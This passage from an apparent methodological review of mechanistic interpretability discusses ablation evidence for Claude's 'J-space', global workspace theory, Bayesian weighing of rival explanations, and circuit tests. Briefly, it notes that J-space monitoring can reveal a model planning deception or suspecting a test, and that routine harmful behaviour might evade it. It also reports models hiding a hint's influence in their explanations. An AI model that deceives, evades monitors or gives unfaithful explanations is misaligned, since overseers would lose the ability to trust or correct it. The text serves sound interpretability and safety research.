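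Gurnee and colleagues provide evidence that the J-space misses such content. They built a second lens for whole words by averaging activations from passages where the word was about to appear. They tested both lenses on two-step questions whose intermediate concept took one to four tokens to write. The original lens did much worse when the concept was longer, while the new lens did about equally well at every length. Using the new lens to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. Swapping the first fragments of the names with the original lens did not.

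This objection weakens any claim that the unaffected tasks bypass the workspace, because those tasks might use content that the ablation left in place. It doesn't weaken the finding that removing the nameable content harms two-step reasoning. Repeating the ablation with the whole-word lens would show whether any of the five tasks then fail.

### Many ways to divide an activation

The lens vectors overlap and outnumber the dimensions, so many different combinations can describe the same activation. A greedy search picks the combination by adding one vector at a time, and the split between J-space and remainder depends on how many vectors it may use. Gurnee and colleagues used 16 in one experiment and 25 in another. They also note that the search can pick a close but wrong number, such as "26" while the model is still computing "21". The total effect of removing ten vectors is therefore more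 trustworthy than the list of words attached to them.

The control with random directions may be too weak to show that the lens picks out special directions. If an activation has 5,000 components, a random direction contains on average 1/5,000 of its squared length. Removing ten random directions therefore takes away about 0.2%, while removing the ten most active lens vectors would presumably take away much more. A fair control would change the activation by the same amount as removing the lens vectors. The researchers used such controls in a separate experiment, where Claude described its own stream of consciousness. Removing lens vectors made its language flat and mechanical, while other changes of the same size left it nearly normal. The fourteen tasks need the same control, particularly the seven on which the model did badly.

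The swaps that used averaged activations address this worry better, because the researchers obtained each concept's representation without the lens before testing which part of it mattered. In another comparison, removing the Jacobian lens's vector for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's vector for the same word. These results show that the J-space captures the influential part of these concepts better than the obvious alternatives, but not that it is the only correct division.

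### Rerouting after damage

A task can also survive ablation because the network compensates for the loss. At each layer of the band, the researchers remove that layer's ten most active vectors, so anything the model writes back into the J-space within the band will probably be removed again. Layers after the band could still rebuild it.

In the swap experiments, most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the J-space coordinates were held fixed, which shows that such rebuilding happens. An ablation over a narrow band may therefore do little, because later layers restore the missing concept from the other 90% of the activation. This could be one reason ablation over the heavy range does so much damage to two-step questions.

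The unaffected tasks might never use the J-space, or they might normally use it and fall back on something else. The Spanish experiment makes the second possibility less likely for continuing a passage, because a swap leaves a plausible value in place and so is less likely to trigger backups. To distinguish the two possibilities for the other tasks, researchers would need the equivalent of co-ablation, with the J-space content as the primary set.

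### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims in their commentary. The weakest is that some of Claude's representations are privileged, meaning the model can report them and reason with them flexibly. A stronger claim is that these representations form one stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this stream is a global workspace as the theory describes it, collecting information from specialised modules and broadcasting it back to all of them.

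Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for the weakest claim is strong, but they aren't convinced of the others. Gurnee and colleagues showed that the model's weights respond much more strongly to lens vectors than to most other directions, which looks like broadcasting. Butlin and colleagues reply that the lens selects vectors with large effects on later output, so one should roughly expect these vectors to have wide influence, even if each exerts it in its own way.

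Ablating attention heads gives better evidence for a shared mechanism. The researchers identified the 1% of heads in the workspace range that copy lens vectors most strongly and faithfully between tokens. In an earlier experiment, they had added a concept's vector to the model's activations and asked the model what thought they had injected. Removing the copying heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not lower it. Butlin and colleagues still find the evidence on these heads inconclusive, because a high average score is possible even if each head carries only a fraction of the J-space.

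Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory, are more enthusiastic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the discovery a landmark. Their main reservation about an early draft was that it lacked evidence of "ignition". In the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either sets off a large, sustained response or fades away, with little in between. They suggested testing whether the J-space also switches on abruptly.

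Gurnee and colleagues then fed Claude mixtures of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, in place of a single name in sentences. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them. This measurement doesn't rely on the lens, so it independently supports the idea that something changes at the depth where the lens starts to produce meaningful words.

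Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test based on conditioning experiments, in which people can link two events without awareness if the events overlap, but not if there is a gap between them. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words in between. Dehaene and Naccache report preliminary results in which removing J-space content impaired the model at longer gaps but not when there was no gap. The rule is the same in both conditions, so this comparison is better matched than the fourteen tasks, although a longer gap may also make the task harder.

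They list several differences from the brain. The brain's workspace depends on loops that sustain activity over time, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass. The theory also predicts special neurons with long connections, while the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else. Dehaene and Naccache think that consciousness is nothing more than this kind of access to information, so they take the results as evidence for some degree of it. Butlin and colleagues treat subjective experience as a separate question and remain highly uncertain about it.

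The third response, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Such replications are valuable because nobody outside Anthropic can ablate Claude itself. The Gemma readout in *J-Space* is a much smaller check, since it reproduces the lens but not the ablations. *J-Space* also describes the selectivity as substantial but not absolute, because stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can make Claude's answers incoherent.

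### Workspaces that researchers build

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) builds small artificial agents that contain a workspace, which avoids the problem of locating one. The agents also have a self-model, a component that represents the agent's own state, as some rival theories of consciousness require. Removing the self-model destroyed the agents' ability to judge how confident they should be, but left their task performance intact. Removing the whole workspace made measures of access to information collapse, while shrinking it made them decline gradually.

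In these agents, researchers know what the ablation removed. But the designer decided which components depend on the workspace, so its necessity partly reflects that decision, and we learn little from it about networks that could have learned another arrangement. Nobody designed the J-space in Claude, so finding that it matters was a real discovery, but researchers have to rely on an imperfect lens to determine what it contains. He and Wu's transplant test showed that even when a workspace is built into a network, further experiments are needed to determine whether it carries a finished answer or information used to produce one.

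### What survives the objections

The best-supported claim is that when the Claude models tested answer two-step questions, the J-space carries much of the intermediate answer that later layers use. Removing the J-space's ten most active directions over a wide range of layers leaves Sonnet 4.5 almost unable to answer such questions. The swaps and the split into two components also support the claim, and the three kinds of evidence have different weaknesses.

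The experiments support only a narrower claim about selectivity. The same ablation hardly affects five tasks in which the model classifies, chooses or extracts, and the Spanish experiment shows that Claude can use one piece of information with or without the J-space, depending on the task. The claim that deliberate reasoning needs the J-space and automatic processing doesn't is therefore too broad. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. They suggest treating independence from it as "an operational definition of automaticity", but that definition would make the claim true whatever the experiments found.

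In safety monitoring, reading the J-space can reveal that a model suspects a test or is planning to deceive, but they similarly do not claim that every such plan must appear there. A harmful behaviour that training has made routine might bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does.

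## How rival explanations should weaken a claim

Claude's failure at two-step questions after the J-space ablation fits several accounts. The J-space might be the only place the model holds intermediate answers, it might be just the usual place, or the ablation might hurt the hardest tasks most. When rival accounts all predict a result, observing it gives little reason to prefer one of them, however large the effect.

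Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. For any claim and any rival to it,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the rival is true)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds that the claim is true by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a researcher removes a group of neurons, and the network gets much worse at arithmetic but hardly worse at anything else. The neurons could be the network's only route to the answer, or the main route with an alternative available. Or they could have no special role, and removing them causes general disruption that happens to show up in arithmetic. All the inputs in this table are illustrative, including the priors, which are the probabilities before the experiment.

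| Account | Prior | Chance of a selective drop | After the drop | Chance that a search finds no alternative | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only route | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Main route, with an alternative | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| General disruption | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.13 |

The fourth column is each prior multiplied by the chance of a selective drop (0.27, 0.32 and 0.06), then divided by the sum of these products, 0.65. A drop is slightly less likely if the network has an alternative, because the alternative might take over.

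The experiment is good evidence that the neurons are involved. The combined probability of the first two accounts, both of which involve them, rises from 0.70 to 0.91. But the odds of "only route" against "main route, with an alternative" rise only from 0.75 to 0.84. A better control against general disruption wouldn't change those odds. Even if it ruled out disruption completely, the probability of "only route" would be just 0.46.

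Now suppose the researcher looks for an alternative, using a search that would find an existing one 60% of the time, and finds nothing. This outcome is certain if the neurons are the only route and has probability 0.4 if an alternative exists. The table also assumes that the search finds nothing under general disruption, which favors that account, because a real search might find the parts actually responsible for the behavior. The probability that the neurons are the only route rises to 0.59, while the probability that they are involved at all falls slightly, to 0.87.

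How far the failed search raises the probability of "only route" depends on how good the search was:

| Chance that the search would find an existing alternative | Probability of "only route" after it finds none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.59 |
| 90% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

A uniqueness claim is therefore no stronger than the search for alternatives, and researchers rarely know how good their search was. They could test it on networks with a known alternative. Gong and colleagues came close to doing this in GPT-2 small, where their score ranked four of the eight documented backup heads in its top eight. That circuit is the best studied in the field, so a search elsewhere may well do worse. Repeating a search adds nothing if it misses the same alternatives each time. A second search that also finds 60% of alternatives, but misses different ones, would raise the probability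 of "only route" from 0.59 to 0.71.

The priors matter too. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.6 for "only route" and 0.1 for an alternative ends up 79% sure of uniqueness after the selective drop. Most of that confidence comes from the prior, because the experiment moved the odds between the two accounts only from 6 to 1 to 6.75 to 1.

The chance of a selective drop under general disruption also depends on how many sets of neurons the researcher tried. If each set has a 0.2 chance of producing one by accident, the chance that at least one of ten independent sets does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The best result of the ten, reported alone, would then be almost no evidence that those neurons are involved. This is a reason to fix a prediction before collecting the data that test it. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a pipeline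 that begins with researchers registering a prediction and then testing it blind on models they have not yet examined.

### Which rivals count

A rival explanation that is merely possible shouldn't weaken a claim much, because anyone can invent endless rivals. A rival deserves serious weight when there is a known precedent for it. Researchers have found backup heads, neurons whose activation is nearly the same on every question, and dormant pathways that an intervention can switch on, so anyone who reports an ablation has to consider these. The possibility that a large language model runs two complete mechanisms side by side deserves less weight, since Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in 2024.

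A rival explanation also needs a mechanism definite enough for us to judge how probable the result would be if the rival were true. "Something else might be responsible" is too vague for that. A definite enough rival is that the neurons supply a constant signal that later layers need, which predicts that replacing their activations with averages will do no harm.

The most useful rival explanations predict something different from the claim. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for grading claims that a component implements some computation, has a separate verdict, "underdetermined", for cases where nobody has yet tested the difference. Its *Verdict* on such claims gives the example of a circuit that completes Python docstrings, which describe what a function does and what arguments it takes. The circuit might track which variable belongs to which argument, or it might copy whatever stands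 at a fixed distance. Patching results fit both accounts, but prompts that list the variables in a different order from the arguments would separate them. Under the framework, two accounts that no experiment could separate count as different notations for one claim, like the two XOR formulas that differ only in what 0 and 1 mean.

Several kinds of evidence together strengthen a claim only if each would be unlikely under the rival explanation. The attention heads in Quirke's study failed the fourth test after passing up to three others, which a head can pass by carrying general information about the prompt.

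Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, shows why a control should test the right rival explanation. The study gave language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but when asked to explain their answers, the models credited the hint in at most 6.4% of cases. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the hint.

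In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the hint almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.95), and intervening on it had the largest effect in the study. The effect was reliably larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry, a control that many papers would have accepted. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure, but with the hint labels scrambled so that it could not represent the hint. Intervening on this direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The random direction tested whether any direction with similar geometry would produce the effect, while the scrambled labels tested a more credible rival explanation, that any direction found by this procedure would.

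Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the models' use of the hint is "not established", since the explanation could draw on the hint through a route the experiment didn't intervene on. One test succeeded in a fourth model, but the interventions it compared had changed the activations by unequal amounts. Eftekharizadeh reports the success along with this problem and does not change the criterion.

### How published claims compare with their evidence

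Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose matching the wording of a claim to its evidence using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung, association, concerns whether *A* goes with *B*. The middle rung, intervention, concerns whether changing *A* changes *B*. The top rung, the counterfactual, concerns whether changing *A* would have changed *B* in this particular case. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. A classifier that reads a concept from activations provides evidence of association, while ablation and patching provide evidence from interventions.

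Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim, which ablation alone cannot establish. I think this overstates the gap between the evidence and the claim in a neural network, where a researcher can rerun the identical prompt with one activation changed. It remains uncertain which replacement value to use and what to hold fixed, and Joshi and colleagues list the conditions under which patching answers the counterfactual question as an open problem. For uniqueness, they acknowledge that the gap exists because the evidence is consistent with several explanations, and that it has nothing to do with the rungs of the causal ladder.

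They also measured how often published claims go beyond their evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Of the 185 it could score, 53.5% used wording that implied a higher rung than the method reached. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers. Abstracts had the same rate as the rest of the text, so their short length doesn't explain the overclaiming.

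The exact figure is uncertain. It falls to 47.0% without the cases that rest only on a phrase like "the circuit" or a conventional verb, and to 41.9% when the same model repeats the task with a fixed prompt. The scoring guide puts "encodes" on the top rung, but the paper's checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. Strong wording seems to be common and its meaning unsettled. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are wrong.

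Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for the assumptions that make a causal conclusion follow from an experiment. For activation patching, these include that the chosen parts account for every pathway and that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Economists routinely state such assumptions, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. They want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test or stress the main ones, and explain what would change if those failed.

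Lin and Liu's main audit covered ten well-known papers. None had a section on assumptions, though six discussed some of their assumptions. Five treated a performance measure, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as if it established the causal claim, and three more partly did so. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and used one coder, so the counts are not estimates for the field. Some of the coding also seems harsh. For example, they record no test that could have refuted the indirect-object circuit, although Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads that would show it was incomplete and reported finding some.

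A second audit, with two coders, found no section on assumptions in any of 30 papers. Lin and Liu call this their most robust result, but it is almost no evidence that the papers lack such sections. The coders read only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they would have found none whether or not the papers had them, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Tests against an explicit alternative

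Researchers can also build the rival and run the same analysis on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with networks whose weights are random. If *B* random networks go through the analysis and *k* of them score at least as well as the trained one, the probability of so good a score by chance is estimated as

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *B*)

Twenty random networks are enough to reach *p* = 1/21, or 0.048. The paper applied the test to classifiers that read information from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google. Classifiers trained to detect whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but no layer's advantage over 100 random networks was statistically significant. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already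 in the vectors for the words themselves and survives random layers, so the comparison tests what the network's computation adds.

A fully random network is a poor comparison for ablation because it has no ability for ablation to remove. Milder alternatives on the paper's list, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained version of the network, may work better. The paper also recommends that researchers report how poorly their best explanation fits and how much it varies with the analysis.

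Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed tests for circuits in particular. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the rest of the model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. Any remaining relation suggests that task information survives outside the circuit.
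- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate what an irrelevant connection does, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those.

Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed minimality. The indirect-object circuit and one for choosing a later year (as in "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19…") failed all three. These two still reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections, so they were far from arbitrary. But about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and half of those in the later-year circuit, were dispensable.

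Shi and colleagues also found a problem with using damage to measure importance. When they patched in activations from an altered prompt, removing either of the same two circuits did more harm than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit can pass either when there is no difference or when the test is too weak to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss real differences. A search that finds no alternatives has the same problem when its chance of finding an existing one is unknown.

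### Graded verdicts

Barez and colleagues offer numerical scores, including a specificity score, which is the effect on the target task divided by the total effect on all the tasks tested. For the invented arithmetic neurons, this is 42/(42 + 12 + 3), or 0.74. The researchers acknowledge that any threshold for success may lack a theoretical basis. The score also doesn't show which rival explanations remain.

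Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* uses tiers instead, each with its own minimum evidence:

1. **Proposed:** a precise, testable claim with some measurement behind it but no causal evidence.
2. **Causally suggestive:** removing the part does more damage than removing random parts of the same number.
3. **Mechanistically supported:** the part is also sufficient, its effect is specific, and the result holds up when the prompts, the ablation method or the random seed change.
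4. **Triangulated:** methods with different weaknesses agree.
5. **Validated within a stated scope:** researchers know what every component does, and the account has predicted a new quantitative result.

A claim's weakest kind of evidence sets its tier, so a strong result in one area can't make up for an unreliable measurement in another. A claim can also move down. Mechanistic Validity lowered its assessment of the indirect-object circuit when the circuit's faithfulness turned out to depend on the ablation method. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* recommends the second or third tier as the default for most circuits found in one model on one task.

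Yavuz's twelve neurons passed the random-neuron control under zero ablation, so by the usual standards they would count as causally suggestive. But Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I1 — Necessity* requires damage under at least two ablation methods, and mean ablation caused none, so the claim would fail.

The labels still depend on whoever applies them. A sample verdict in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* calls the three name movers both necessary and sufficient for their role in the indirect-object task, with 87% of the behaviour recovered. But removing all three barely lowers the margin, and Wang and colleagues reported the 87% figure for the whole 26-head circuit. The example may be meant only as a template, but a reader who trusted the label would be misled.

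### Cost and usefulness

Barez and colleagues concede that a full evaluation could take too much computation to be practical in large studies. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" argues that several comparisons need no more than one forward pass each, and that researchers can reuse activations they have already recorded. This makes controls against chance practical, but not tests of uniqueness claims, because no quick search covers all the combinations of parts in a large model. Researchers who can't run that search can still make the weaker claim without extra computation.

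Lin and Liu consider the worry that a required section on assumptions would become boilerplate, and they leave it to reviewers to tell substantive statements from perfunctory ones. That is a lot to ask. A checklist works better when an outsider can verify the answers, such as whether the researchers tried a second replacement value.

The pragmatic view, which judges explanations by how well they support prediction and control, raises a deeper objection. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* describes a disagreement between Neel Nanda, who wants researchers to judge progress by practical results even when their understanding is partial, and Leo Gao, who defends a long-term effort to find circuits that are both necessary and sufficient. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a practice task justifies confidence elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on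 that task but fail on the real one.

I think a claim needs only as much support as its use demands. If the aim is to suppress an unwanted answer on a known set of prompts, checking that the answer disappears on those prompts is a direct test. The same result is weak evidence that a dangerous ability is gone for good, because a backup mechanism might take over only on other prompts or after further training.

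### What each experiment supports

The claims below hold for the network, prompts and replacement values that the researchers tested.

| Experiment and result | Claim it supports | Stronger claim it does not support | Test that would upgrade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a part to zero damages an ability, and random parts do not | The part matters when set to zero | The part carries information specific to the answer | Replace its activation with averages and with values from comparable prompts |
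| The damage is much greater on one task than on others of equal difficulty | The part contributes more to that task than to the others tested | The part is a module for that task | Find an input on which rival accounts of its function predict different answers |
| The ability fails under several replacement methods | The part is necessary in this network | Every network with the ability needs such a part | Train networks in which the part cannot form |
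| Removing a part does little damage | The network can manage without it | The network does not normally use it | Measure its direct contribution, then remove it together with suspected backups |
| A circuit works with everything else ablated | The circuit is sufficient | The network normally works this way, or has no other way | Remove the circuit from the full network and search for others |
| A search for alternatives finds none | Uniqueness is more probable than before | The mechanism is unique | Measure how often the search finds a planted alternative, then add a search with different blind spots |
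| A classifier reads a variable from the activations | The information is present | The network uses it | Intervene on the variable, with a direction fitted to scrambled labels as a control |
| A transplanted activation produces the answer that only one account predicts | The part carries what that account says | The whole network follows the proposed algorithm | Transplant the algorithm's other variables, and repeat the analysis on an untrained copy |
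| Several similar networks contain the same kind of part | Such networks tend to develop it | The ability requires it | Look for the ability in a network with a different architecture |
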